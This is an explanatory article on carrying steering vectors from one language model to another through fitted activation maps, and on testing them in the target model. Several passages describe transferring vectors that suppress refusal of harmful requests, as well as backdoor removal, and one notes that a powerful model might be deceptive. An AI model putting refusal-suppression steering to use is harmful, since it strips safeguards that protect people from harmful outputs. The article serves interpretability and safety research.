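# Can a Steering Vector Transferred From Another Model Be Trusted Without Local Validation?

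## Steering vectors, and what it means to transfer one and to validate it locally

A steering vector is a direction that an engineer adds to a language model's internal activations while the model runs, to make some behaviour more or less likely. This takes little compute and does not change the model's weights. Researchers have used steering vectors to make models refuse more or less often, write in a happier tone, or admit that they do not know an answer. Finding a good vector takes work, though, and the result is specific to one model, so an engineer may want to transfer an existing vector instead. To do this, the engineer passes a vector found in one model (the source model) through a fitted function (the map) and adds the output to the activations of another (the target model). The transferred vector may not have the same effect in the target model. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026)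 tested transfer on 110 pairs of models in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, and they describe the earlier evidence as mixed.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes the steps. A tokenizer turns the text into token numbers, and a lookup table turns each token number into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, adding information from other tokens. The last step converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The vectors inside the stack are the model's activations. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the model Braun studied, has 32 layers, and each activation is a list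 of 4,096 numbers.

A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It adds something to it. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, write this as

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

where $h_l$ is the vector on its way into a layer and $F_l$ is whatever that layer computes from it. The running total is the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything the layers so far have contributed. This is why steering is so simple to carry out: an engineer's vector joins the sum just as a layer's own output does, and all the later layers work from the altered total.

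Steering with a vector is useful only if the concept being steered corresponds to a direction. Braun separates a weak form of this assumption (some features are approximately directions) from a strong one (nearly all are), and judges the strong form almost certainly false for language models. Steering needs only the weak form to hold for the chosen concept. Even then, the concept's direction may not be at right angles to those of other features. Braun calls such features entangled, and pushing along the direction of one also moves the other.

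### From examples to a vector

Suppose someone wants a model to say "I don't know" more often. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, built such a vector in each of three models. They collected questions that nobody could answer (the passage lacks the fact, the arithmetic problem has no solution, the premise is false) and comparable questions with answers. They ran the model on both groups and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. Then they averaged within each group and subtracted:

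$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{unanswerable}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{answerable})$$

This is the difference of means, the most common way to get a steering vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups share and keeps whatever separates them, including unintended differences. For example, if the unanswerable questions are also longer, $v$ will partly encode length. Lim and colleagues suspected this kind of contamination, so they computed a vector for each of the three question types and kept the component the vectors shared.

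Steering then replaces $h$ by

$$h + \alpha v$$

at a chosen layer, usually at every token while the model writes its answer. The multiplier $\alpha$ is the strength. A positive value pushes towards "I don't know" and a negative one pushes away from it. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, which makes that run a natural control; *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) pairs it with a decoding rule that always takes the likeliest token, so that any difference between two outputs comes from $\alpha$ alone.

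As an invented example, suppose activations have two entries instead of 4,096, and the average activation is (3, 1) on unanswerable questions and (1, 2) on answerable ones. Then $v$ = (2, −1). Adding $v$ at strength 0.5 to a typical answerable question's activation moves it from (1, 2) to (2, 1.5), halfway to the unanswerable average, and the remaining layers process the shifted activation.

### Reading a concept and changing it

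A direction can also serve as a probe, which detects whether a concept is present in the activations without changing the model. The probe multiplies the activation by the direction, entry by entry, and adds the products to get a score. With (2, −1) as the probe, the unanswerable average scores 5 and the answerable average scores 0, so a threshold of 2.5 can sort new questions into the two groups.

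Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain why the best direction for detecting a concept need not be the best for changing it. A good detector gives less weight to any axis along which examples of the same class vary a lot, because a high value there is weak evidence of the class. Suppose that in the toy model the variance within each class is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between them. Fisher's discriminant divides each entry of the difference between the class means by the variance along that axis, which gives (0.5, −1). The resulting probe gives more weight to the second axis, although the class means differ most along the first. A transferred direction that detects a concept well in the target model may therefore still steer it badly.

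### Why nobody can simply copy the vector

If the target's activations have three entries, (2, −1) cannot be added to them. Having the same number of entries would not help much, because training two models separately does not tie the first axis of one to the first axis of the other. If a target were identical to the toy source except that its two axes were swapped, its own "I don't know" vector would be (−1, 2), and adding the copied (2, −1) would push it towards answering.

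Sadeghi and Becker give this mismatch of dimensions and axes as the reason a direction needs translating. Scale also differs between models. They measured an average within-class variance per entry of about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so a push that is large in the first model would be negligible in the second. Depth differs as well. The models that Armstrong and colleagues compared have between 16 and 80 layers, and the same content can emerge at different depths.

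Closely related models are the exception. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swapped vectors directly among a base model and its instruction-tuned and mathematics versions, which all have the same number of layers and activation size. The vectors usually kept some of their benefit. These models share the same original weights, so their axes are less likely to have diverged.

Other pairs of models need a map from the source's activations to the target's. To fit one, an engineer runs both models on the same texts and finds a function, usually linear with an offset, that predicts the target's activations from the source's. The carried vector is the source's steering vector after it has been mapped into the target. The native vector is learned in the target itself for the same concept, which makes it the obvious comparison for the carried vector.

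### Why people transfer vectors

The most obvious reason to transfer a steering vector is that new models keep replacing old ones. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, point out that a probe or steering vector built for one model does not apply directly to its successor or to a competing model, and that rebuilding such tools takes more work as releases become more frequent. Another reason is model size. Bello and colleagues hope to use small models for inexpensive experiments whose findings also hold in large ones.

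Another reason to transfer a vector is a shortage of labels for the target model, though how much labelling this saves depends heavily on the concept. Lim and colleagues' questions are unanswerable for any model, so the same labelled set can be reused and a native vector takes one more run over it. Sadeghi and Becker instead collected six answers to each of 4,000 trivia questions from the model under study and labelled a question unknown if all six were wrong. Those labels apply only to that model, so a new target would need another 24,000 answers collected and judged, which a transferred vector could avoid. Armstrong and colleagues make a similar distinction. A refusal vector needs only prompts sorted into harmful and harmless, so transferring it saves no labelling, whereas a direction that picks out correct answers requires someone to know the answers.

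The remaining motive is older and is about trust. The forum post *Toy Problem* sets the task of using a simple model's representation of detective stories to point a much stronger model at the same concept, as practice for doing this with human values. One reader suggested taking a detective-story vector from GPT-2 small, an early and weak language model, and using a linear map to transfer it into the larger GPT-2 XL. The reader worried that a vector found directly in a powerful model might not do what its finder wanted, perhaps because the model was deceptive. Nobody would have tuned the weak model's vector or the map to make the final output look right, so if the strong model then wrote more detective stories, that would be good evidence of a real shared direction.

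This is a decent argument, but the map is fitted to the strong model's activations, so the carried vector is not wholly independent of them. The argument also depends on observing the result, since the commenter's conditions were that the vector works in the small model *and* that the translated vector visibly works in the large one. Without the second check, there is almost no evidence.

### What local validation is

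Local validation means testing how the vector affects the target model's behaviour at the layer, strength and kind of use planned for deployment. To validate the "I don't know" vector in a customer-service assistant, for example, an engineer would ask the assistant typical customer questions, first without the vector and then with it applied at the planned layer and strength. The engineer would then count how often the vector makes the assistant decline questions it had answered wrongly, and how often it makes the assistant decline questions it had answered correctly.

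Local validation means testing a vector in the setting where it will be used, as well as on the model it will steer. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) distinguishes a change of target model from a change of deployment context, and varies only the context while keeping the model and vector fixed. Passing tests in short chats does not validate a vector for an agent that works through long tasks with tools.

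Discussions of transfer often run together three jobs that all involve running the target.

| Job | What the target runs on | Labels | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the map | Texts that the source also processes, no steering | None | Paired activations, and from them the map |
| Learning a native vector | Examples with and without the concept, no steering | One per example | The target's own vector |
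| Testing behaviour | Prompts from the planned use, with steering | None to run, but someone must judge the outputs | A measured change in behaviour |

The word "label-free" causes much of the confusion. Armstrong and colleagues use it to mean that no label from the target goes into building the carried vector. They still tested every carried refusal vector on held-out prompts, and they used the target's native vectors to set the strength, choosing the lowest of five settings at which the native vector made the target refuse half of a set of harmless requests. An engineer with no native vector would usually find a working strength by trying several and looking at the outputs, which is already a small behavioural test.

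Anyone who can transfer a steering vector and use it also has the access needed to validate it locally. Fitting the map requires reading the target model's activations, and steering requires writing to them. A person who can do both can also generate text with the vector switched on. Armstrong and colleagues note that models available only through a company's interface do not offer this access, and that anyone who has it could look for the direction in the target directly. Skipping validation saves the effort of choosing prompts, generating answers and judging them. Judging takes the most work, but software can do much of it. Lim and colleagues had another language model score the answers and checked its scores against human annotations.

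Those tests have to catch three kinds of failure. An off-target effect is any change in behaviour other than the intended one. For example, Lim and colleagues found that steering a model away from "I don't know" also weakened its refusal of harmful requests. Concept drift is a change in what a direction does after it was found, which the mapping, a model update or a new setting of use can cause. Partial correspondence means that the two models represent or use the concept in only partly the same way, so even an accurate map produces a vector with only part of the intended effect.

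## Carrying a vector into another model: the map, the layer and the strength

To transfer a steering vector, an engineer needs a map between the two models' activations, a layer in each model and a strength. The map comes from an ordinary regression on unlabelled texts, but that regression cannot determine which layer of the target model the vector will work in or how strongly to apply it. In the studies described below, researchers found the target layer and strength by steering the target model and reading its output.

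### Fitting the map

Call the source model A and the target model B. The usual procedure is short:

1. Run both models on the same texts.
2. At one chosen layer in each model, record the activation at the last token of every text. Each text then gives a pair, $h_A$ and $h_B$.
3. Fit a matrix $M$ and an offset $b$ so that $M h_A + b$ predicts $h_B$ as closely as possible.
4. Multiply the source's steering vector $v$ by $M$ and rescale the result to a standard length. This is the carried vector.

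The last token is a convenient place to compare models. Different model families often split the same text into different tokens, so the tokens can't be matched one by one. Sudakov and colleagues also point out that only the last token's activation can draw on the whole prompt. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 texts made from 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each used once in full and once cut off halfway. Armstrong and colleagues started from 5,400 ordinary questions, 600 from each of nine subject areas.

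Step 3 is a ridge regression, which minimises

$$\sum_x \|h_B(x) - M h_A(x) - b\|^2 + \lambda \|M\|^2$$

The first term is the squared prediction error, summed over the texts. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the squares of all the entries in $M$, multiplied by a number $\lambda$. If A's activations have 4,096 entries, the regression has to estimate 4,096 coefficients for each entry of B's, and a few thousand texts are too few to determine that many reliably. Without the penalty, $M$ would partly fit chance patterns in the sample. Engineers try several values of $\lambda$ and keep the one whose map best predicts B's activations on texts left out of the fit. However, the penalty shrinks $M$ most along directions in which A's activations hardly vary across the fitting texts, so the map can reduce the vector for a concept that those texts barely touch to almost zero.

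On neutral sentences kept out of the fitting, Sadeghi and Becker's maps reached an $R^2$ of 0.48 to 0.70, so they predicted roughly half to two thirds of the variation in the target's activations. A more flexible function helps only a little. When Armstrong and colleagues tried kernel regression, which can fit nonlinear relationships, $R^2$ at half depth rose from 0.47 to 0.53, which left most of the variation that the linear map missed still unexplained.

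### Why the offset drops out

Step 4 uses $M$ but leaves out $b$, because $b$ cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. In the earlier toy example, the source had an average activation of (3, 1) on unanswerable questions and (1, 2) on answerable ones, which gave the "I don't know" vector $v$ = (2, −1). Suppose the target holds the same information, but with the first entry multiplied by ten and then $b$ = (5, 3) added. Its averages are then (35, 4) and (15, 5), and their difference is (20, −1), which is also the result of multiplying $v$ by $M$.

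The same holds for any push. If the source's activation moves from $h$ to $h + v$, the mapped activation moves by

$$\big(M(h + v) + b\big) - \big(Mh + b\big) = Mv$$

Sending $v$ through the whole map, including the offset $b$, would give (25, 2) instead, and the second entry would have the wrong sign. The same $b$ would also be added to every carried vector, whatever the concept, making unrelated vectors look alike. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) leaves the offset out for this reason. Armstrong and colleagues also avoid the problem by sending every example's activation through the full map and then taking the difference of means, so that $b$ cancels.

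### Probes travel by the reverse map

A steering vector is a displacement, whereas a probe turns an activation into a score. Someone who wants to use A's probe $w$ on model B has B's activation in hand and needs the score that $w$ would have given in A. That calls for a map in the other direction, $h_A \approx N h_B + c$. Substituting it into the score gives

$$w^\top h_A \approx w^\top (N h_B + c) = (N^\top w)^\top h_B + w^\top c$$

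So the direction to use in B is $N^\top w$, where $N^\top$ is the reverse map with its rows and columns swapped. The constant $w^\top c$ shifts all scores equally, so it does not affect how the probe ranks texts, but an engineer who keeps the source model's threshold has to add it back to the scores.

In the toy pair, the reverse map divides the first entry by ten, so the probe (2, −1) becomes (0.2, −1). The new probe gives the target's two averages scores of 3 and −2, and adding the constant 2 restores the original scores of 5 and 0. Sending the probe forwards through $M$ would have produced (20, −1). Its score would depend almost entirely on the first entry, and any noise there would swamp the second. A single direction used for both steering and probing in the source therefore becomes two different directions in the target.

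$M$ has no exact inverse when the two models' activations have different numbers of entries, so Sadeghi and Becker fit the reverse map $N$ as a separate regression. Chen and colleagues train the two maps together and add a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back doesn't recover the original. Chen and colleagues also arrive at the same two rules using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features and give each feature one direction for detecting it and another for writing it back. The detecting directions transfer through the reverse map and the writing directions through the forward map. Even when the right rule is used for each, probes tend to transfer better than steering vectors.

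### The first demonstrations

Several groups showed in 2025 that carried vectors can work. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, transferred vectors for two safety tasks, making a model refuse harmful prompts and removing a backdoor (a planted behaviour that a hidden trigger switches on). Armstrong and colleagues note that this work was limited to models with at most 3 billion parameters and to maps trained on each task's own data. Bello and colleagues mapped a "talk about dogs" vector from Gemma-2B, a small Google model, into the 9-billion-parameter version. Given one unfinished sentence, the larger model wrote about a new religion without steering and about a dog-catcher and fleas with the carried vector.

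Chen and colleagues worked with a similar pair, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and tried to switch the language of the answer. They built a vector for each language from 100 sentence pairs in the proceedings of the European Parliament and carried it into the larger model. For some languages the carried vector did about as well as the native one, and for others it did very little. The effect was moderate when averaged over languages, but no individual language showed a moderate effect.

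In the same work, Chen and colleagues ran an experiment to estimate how much a map loses. They ran the 2B model through about three quarters of its layers, mapped its activations into the 9B model at a similar depth and let the 9B model finish the calculation. The loss, a measure of error in predicting the next token, was 39% higher than when the 9B model ran alone. The increase was 11% between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. Steering can succeed through a map this lossy because the map only has to preserve the steering vector's own direction well. But a map with a good overall fit may still fail to preserve a particular direction.

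Chen and colleagues paired models only within a family, where the models have much of their training data in common. Models from different families share less. Methods other than ridge regression can also connect them, and each makes its own assumption about how two models differ.

### Rotations

A rotation is the most restrictive alternative to ridge regression. It can turn the source's space, or mirror it, but it cannot stretch it. It therefore assumes that the two models place their concepts at the same angles and in the same proportions, and differ only in which way the whole arrangement faces. The best-fitting rotation has a closed form, the orthogonal Procrustes solution. Take the cross-covariance between the two sets of activations and factor it by singular value decomposition into $U \Sigma V^\top$. All the stretching is in $\Sigma$, so drop it and keep

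$$R = U V^\top$$

If the two models' activations differ in dimension, $R$ acts as a rotation only on the part of the space that it matches up. A rotation also transfers probes and steering vectors by the same matrix, because its inverse is its transpose, and transposing that again gives back $R$. A rotation could not map between the toy pair above, because that map stretches one axis tenfold.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested how much this restriction weakens the transfer. They fitted their main rotations on word vectors instead of activations. A word's vector is the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, at that position or later. They fitted the rotations on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others, across 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families. For each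 test word, they steered the target model with the carried vector, recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words shifted, and compared these shifts with those produced by the target's native vector. Steering towards "dog", for example, should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". The rank correlation between the two sets of shifts was 0.78 at middle depth and 0.72 in late layers. Ridge regression reached 0.85 and 0.78, so Murphy and Brostow credit the rotation with 92% of the best linear map's performance.

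The 92% is a ratio of correlations, not a share of the native vector's effect. Correlation compares the shape of two patterns and ignores their size, so a carried vector with a tenth of the native effect could still score 1. Murphy and Brostow measured size in a harder setting, carrying vectors from language models into image classifiers that had never seen text. There the rotation achieved 84% of what ridge regression did, but only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector, compared with 27% for ridge regression.

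Evening out the source's variances before the rotation and restoring the target's variances afterwards removed nearly all of ridge regression's advantage, raising the correlations to 0.84 and 0.77. So the two models differ mostly in orientation and, to a smaller degree, in scale along each axis.

Why a rotation comes so close is an open question. The standard training objective determines a model's representation only up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch the representation by any amount. Murphy and Brostow argue that the normalisation step before each layer, which rescales the activation to a standard length, fixes the angles inside any one model. This does not explain why two separately trained models should end up with the same angles. They conjecture that models trained on different views of one world recover the same relations among concepts.

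### Maps from output embeddings and from anchor texts

An engineer could also fit the map from the two models' weights alone, without running any texts. A language model's last step scores each word by multiplying the final activation with a stored vector for that word, called its output embedding. Two models share thousands of words, so the engineer can pair the output embeddings for each shared word and fit the map on those pairs. But this method assumes that a map that holds at the output also holds in the middle of the model, where steering happens.

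Output embeddings are a poor substitute for a layer's own word vectors when the steering vector acts early in the model. Murphy and Brostow used a map fitted on output embeddings as a baseline, and it did worse than a rotation fitted at the right layer, even though the map could stretch vectors freely. Its correlation was 0.68 at both middle and late depths but only 0.44–0.48 between a fifth and a third of the way through the model, where maps fitted on the layers' own word vectors reached 0.85–0.86.

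Anchor texts let an engineer compare models without fitting a matrix from one to the other. The engineer picks a fixed set of texts, say 200, and describes any activation by how similar it is to the activations of those texts in the same model. Each activation then becomes a list of 200 numbers, whatever the model's width. Among instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, directions for the same behaviour line up closely in such a space, and steering with a shared direction has shifted refusal rates by 46 percentage points in the largest case.

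This approach assumes that texts which are close together in one model are about equally close in the other. Armstrong and colleagues tested a close variant of that assumption. For 136 pairs of models, they measured the distances between the activations of the same prompts in each model and correlated the two sets of distances. The correlation was 0.77 a quarter of the way through the models, 0.65 halfway and 0.49 at three quarters. It was higher within model families than across them. So the assumption holds reasonably well in early layers but less well at the depths where people often steer.

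### Learned layer maps

Most of these methods map one layer of the source to one layer of the target. In October 2026, Sudakov and colleagues removed that restriction with MATCHA, a small network that learns which layers correspond. For each prompt, MATCHA reads the activations from all of the source's layers and computes a separate weighted mixture of them for each target layer. One shared transformation, a matrix followed by a small nonlinear network, then converts each mixture into the target's coordinates. Sudakov and colleagues trained the layer weighting and the transformation together on a set of 1,030 conversations, holding some back to choose settings. The method assumes that the content of a layer in one model is spread over several layers of the other, and that the right mixture can change with the prompt.

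MATCHA was tested on 42 ordered pairs, made from seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One test measured how often a mapped activation was closer to the real activation for the same prompt than to the real activation for any other prompt. This happened 81% of the time when smaller models were mapped into larger ones, compared with 69% for a version of the same network that paired layers by relative depth. Limiting each layer to a single counterpart made every such score worse. In steering tests on three sets of harmful requests, vectors that suppress refusal worked better when transferred through MATCHA than through any other method tested.

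MATCHA steers without producing a single carried vector. It takes the target's activation for the current prompt, maps it into the source, applies the steering vector there and maps the resulting change back. Because the weights depend on the prompt and part of the map is nonlinear, the change added to the target differs from one prompt to the next. The argument that reduced everything to $Mv$ therefore no longer applies, and there is no fixed direction to compare with a native vector. A behavioural test on a handful of prompts is also weaker evidence about other prompts, since each one gets a slightly different intervention. For someone who wants to validate a transferred vector, a plain ridge map may well be the better choice, even if it fits a little worse.

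### Choosing the layer

With a one-to-one map, the engineer has to choose which source layer to pair with which target layer. Many match layers by relative depth, so the middle layer of one model pairs with the middle layer of the other. Chen and colleagues instead picked the target layer whose activations correlated best with those of the source layer, which paired layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B with layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B.

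Neither method shows whether steering works at the chosen layer. Armstrong and colleagues checked this for refusal in 11 models. They added each model's native refusal vector at a quarter, half and three quarters of the model's depth, tried five strengths at each, and counted how many harmless requests the model then refused. The table gives the highest percentage of harmless requests refused at any strength for five of the models. The last column gives the strength they later used, at half depth for the first four models and at three quarters for Qwen2.5-72B.

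| Model | Quarter depth | Half depth | Three quarters | Working strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 100 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38 | 88 | 41 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 100 | 63 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | 100 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.8 |

In Qwen2.5-72B, a large model from Alibaba, the model's own refusal vector had no effect at half depth at any strength, but at three quarters depth it made the model refuse everything. A vector carried over from another model would also have failed at half depth, and an engineer with no native vector for comparison would probably have blamed the map. Using three quarters depth for every model would not work either, because Llama-3.1-8B barely responds there. The right depth can't be inferred from the model family, since the small Qwen model works fine at half depth.

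The accuracy of the map is no guide either, and may mislead. In the same 11 models, the average $R^2$ of a linear map fell from 0.62 at a quarter of the depth to 0.34 at the last layer, so an engineer who went by fit would choose an early layer. But at a quarter of the depth, six of the models refused at most 5% of harmless requests even when steered with their own vectors.

Changing either layer requires a new map, because $M$ is specific to the two layers that supplied the activations. When Armstrong and colleagues changed the layer they used in Qwen2.5-72B, they refitted every map into that model. Removing a direction takes more work than adding it, because removal usually acts on every layer and a direction carried at one depth may not match at the others. Armstrong and colleagues got the best results by fitting a separate map at each layer.

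### Choosing the strength

There is little reason to trust the length of $Mv$ as the size of the push. The ridge penalty shrinks it by an amount that depends on the fitting texts, and the strength that suited the source was tuned to a different model. Sadeghi and Becker and Armstrong and colleagues all keep only the direction and set the size of the push as a fraction of the length of the target's activations.

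This makes strengths easier to compare between models, but it does not make them equal. Armstrong and colleagues' working strengths range from 0.1 to 0.8 of the typical activation length. They differ even between two Gemma models of the same generation, at 0.1 for the 27B version and 0.4 for the 9B. Sadeghi and Becker steered a Llama and a Qwen model at around 0.1 but had to use 0.01 for Gemma-3-12B, where the typical activation length is about 40,000, compared with about 10 and 40 in the other two. Steering Gemma at 0.1 disturbed its predictions on unrelated text about 100 times as much as steering at 0.01, consistent with their observation that the disturbance grows with the square of the strength.

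Strengths in raw units vary even more across models. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, vectors that induce refusal reached half their full effect in chat at a strength of about 5 in Llama-3.1-8B and about 2,320 in Gemma-3-12B.

The strength needs to be roughly right because steering can fail when it is too weak or too strong. Across the 10 models that Armstrong and colleagues used as refusal targets, native vectors made the models refuse an average of 9% of harmless requests at a strength of 0.1, 27% at 0.2, 66% at 0.4 and 88% at 0.8, compared with 2% without steering. At 1.2 the average fell to 74% as the outputs began to break down. If a carried vector looks weak at one strength, that strength may be too low or already past the peak.

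Sweeping several strengths in the target guards against both mistakes, but it creates a problem for anyone who then reports only the best result.

### Why a win rate at a chosen strength says little

According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal's *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (August 2026) found that steering transferred between architectures for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and got worse below that size. Armstrong and colleagues did not see this decline in their own two smallest targets. Agarwal's results seem to be strong evidence for transfer, but *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* reports that they summarize the response to steering as a win rate at a chosen strength, which gives little information about the size of an effect.

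A win rate measures how often an output wins a comparison, regardless of the margin. So a vector that makes every answer slightly more cheerful could win as often as one that fills every answer with exclamation marks.

Comparing the carried vector with the native one does not solve this. If a native vector raised the win rate by 2 percentage points and a carried one raised it by 5, the recovery would be 250%, mostly because the native vector did so little. Matching or beating a native vector is good evidence only if the native vector has a clear effect. The refusal experiments are much easier to interpret in this respect, because their native vectors moved the average from 2% to 66% at a single strength.

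If an engineer tries several strengths for each pair of models and reports only the best, the reported result will tend to be too high, even if the vector does nothing. Suppose a transferred vector has no effect, so its true win rate is 50%, and someone tests it at five strengths with 100 prompts each. Each result has a standard error of 5 points, and the highest of five independent results is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true value. The best strength would therefore show a win rate of about 56%. Averaging over many pairs would not remove this bias, because the selection pushes every pair's figure upward.

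The inflation may be smaller in a real experiment, because results at neighbouring strengths tend to rise and fall together when they come from the same prompts, and because larger samples would reduce the noise. The calculation only shows that a vector that does nothing can appear to produce a gain of five points. To rule that out, an engineer can choose the strength on one set of prompts and measure the win rate on another, and can repeat the same search over strengths with random vectors of the same length.

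## Checking that the map's training data cover the concept

Before steering the target model, an engineer can check whether the texts used to fit a ridge map vary enough along a vector for the map to preserve it. Armstrong and colleagues measured how much of a transferred vector's effect is lost when the texts vary too little, and derived a score that predicts this loss without labels from the target. In their experiments, the choice of fitting texts mattered more than the choice of models.

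### The same refusal vector through different maps

Armstrong and colleagues studied all 110 ordered pairs of 11 instruction-tuned models, which came from five families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. They transferred three directions between the models. One was a refusal vector, the difference of means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They used the other two only for reading. These were a correctness direction, built from 50 labelled questions, which picks the right answer from several candidates, and a sentiment probe, built from 100 labelled reviews. The team repeated the main experiments with five random seeds, drawing new prompts each time.

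They measured refusal steering by the share of harmless requests that the target refused, and defined recovery as

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

where $E_0$ is the rate without steering. If a target refused 2% of harmless requests without steering, 82% with its native vector and 42% with a carried one, recovery would be 40/80, or 50%. Mistral-7B refused few harmful requests to begin with, so they used it only as a source, which left 100 pairs for refusal.

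With the general map, fitted on ordinary questions alone, carried refusal vectors recovered 54% of the native effect on average. With a map fitted only on 600 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, they recovered 2%. Armstrong and colleagues then added 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the ordinary questions, without marking which were which, and recovery rose to 102%. Random directions recovered at most 1%, even when they passed through the general map first, so a large push in an arbitrary direction can't explain the effect. (A carried misalignment vector did not pass this kind of control in another 2026 experiment, by Syed.)

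The 54% average covers targets ranging from 12% for Qwen2.5-7B to 81% for Gemma-2-2B. With 256 prompts of each kind added, every target reached at least 97%, and model family and size made little difference. Llama-3.2-1B's vector recovered 101% in Llama-3.1-70B, and the transfer in the opposite direction recovered 96%.

The added texts need to resemble the ones that produced the vector in both format and topic. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, a set of school science questions, but the correctness direction recovered only 16% of its accuracy gain on ARC. That direction uses the activation after a question and a proposed answer, whereas the texts used to fit the map contained only questions. Adding the candidate answers to 200 questions from each test set, without marking the correct ones, raised recovery to 88%.

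### Why a direction without data shrinks

The cause is the ridge penalty, and a single axis is enough to show how it works. Let $x_j$ be how far text $j$ lies from the average along that axis in the source, and suppose the target's value is exactly $y_j = t x_j$. Ridge regression picks the slope $m$ that minimises

$$\sum_j (y_j - m x_j)^2 + \lambda m^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$m = \frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sum_j x_j^2 + \lambda} = t \cdot \frac{s}{s + \lambda}, \qquad s = \sum_j x_j^2$$

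The fitted slope is the true slope $t$ multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on $s$, the strength of the data along the axis. If $s$ is much larger than the penalty $\lambda$, the factor is close to 1 and the map is nearly right. If the texts never vary along the axis, $s$ and the fitted slope are both zero, whatever the true relation between the models.

In thousands of dimensions the same thing happens along each principal axis of the fitting texts. These axes are at right angles to one another, and the texts' positions along them are uncorrelated. The map multiplies the vector's component along axis $i$ by $s_i/(s_i + \lambda)$ and then applies the true relation between the models. Write $S$ for the shrinking and $T$ for the true relation. On average over the noise in the data,

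$$\text{carried} = T S v, \qquad \text{native} = T v$$

This assumes that the target's activations really are a linear function of the source's, plus an offset and unrelated noise, on both the fitting texts and the examples that define the vector. The coverage score is the share of the vector's length that survives the shrinking:

$$c = \frac{\|S v\|}{\|v\|}$$

A score of 1 means the map loses nothing, and a score of 0 means the fitting texts do not vary along the vector.

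The score also limits how far the carried vector can turn away from the native one. Along each axis the map keeps a fraction $f$ of the component and loses $1 - f$. Since $f$ lies between 0 and 1, $f^2 + (1-f)^2$ is at most 1. Adding up over the axes gives

$$\|Sv\|^2 + \|v - Sv\|^2 \le \|v\|^2$$

so the lost part is no longer than $\|v\|\sqrt{1 - c^2}$. In the target, $T$ can stretch that lost part by at most its largest stretching factor, $\|T\|$. Dividing by the length of the native vector turns this into a limit on the angle $\theta$ between the two vectors:

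$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1 - c^2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\|T\|\,\|v\|}{\|Tv\|}$$

The factor $\kappa$ is 1 if $T$ stretches $v$ as much as it stretches any direction, and it grows if $T$ shrinks $v$ relative to other directions. At $c = 0.95$ and $\kappa = 1$, the angle can be at most 18 degrees. Once $\kappa$ exceeds about 3.2, the right-hand side is larger than 1 and the inequality no longer restricts the angle. The engineer doesn't know $\kappa$, because it depends on the true relation between the models.

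### A worked example

Suppose the fitting texts have strength 900 along one axis and 1 along another, the penalty is 10, and the source's vector is (0.6, 0.8). For simplicity, let the target's axes match the source's, so the native vector is also (0.6, 0.8).

The map keeps 900/910 of the first component (about 99%) and 1/11 of the second (about 9%), so the carried vector is about (0.593, 0.073). Its length is about 0.60, and the original has length 1, so $c$ is also about 0.60. The direction has turned by about 46 degrees, within the 53-degree limit that the formula gives for $\kappa = 1$.

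Engineers normally rescale the carried vector to length 1, which here gives (0.99, 0.12). Rescaling corrects the length but leaves the direction wrong, and it removes the most visible sign of the problem. An engineer who looked only at the rescaled vector could not tell that most of its second component had been lost.

Suppose we add 32 prompts to the training data, with 16 harmful ones two units to one side of the average along the second axis and 16 harmless ones two units to the other side. They raise the strength on that axis by 32 × 2² = 128, from 1 to 129. The map now keeps 129/139 of the second component, the carried vector becomes (0.593, 0.742), $c$ rises to 0.95 and the turn drops below 2 degrees. So 32 prompts can matter more than thousands of ordinary questions if they vary along an axis along which the ordinary questions barely vary.

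If the penalty stays fixed, adding texts to the training data never increases the part of the vector that the data leave uncovered. In practice, engineers choose the penalty again after adding texts, so this holds only approximately.

### How well the score predicts recovery

The table gives the average coverage score and recovery for the refusal vector and for the correctness direction on two question sets, ARC and TruthfulQA (which asks about common misconceptions). "A few" means 16 prompts of each kind for refusal and 10 questions per set for correctness. A negative recovery means answers chosen with the carried direction were worse than those the target chooses without any direction.

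| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal: $c$ | Recovery | ARC: $c$ | Recovery | TruthfulQA: $c$ | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems only | 0.46 | 2% | 0.31 | −65% | 0.32 | 15% |
| Ordinary questions | 0.88 | 54% | 0.58 | 16% | 0.64 | 77% |
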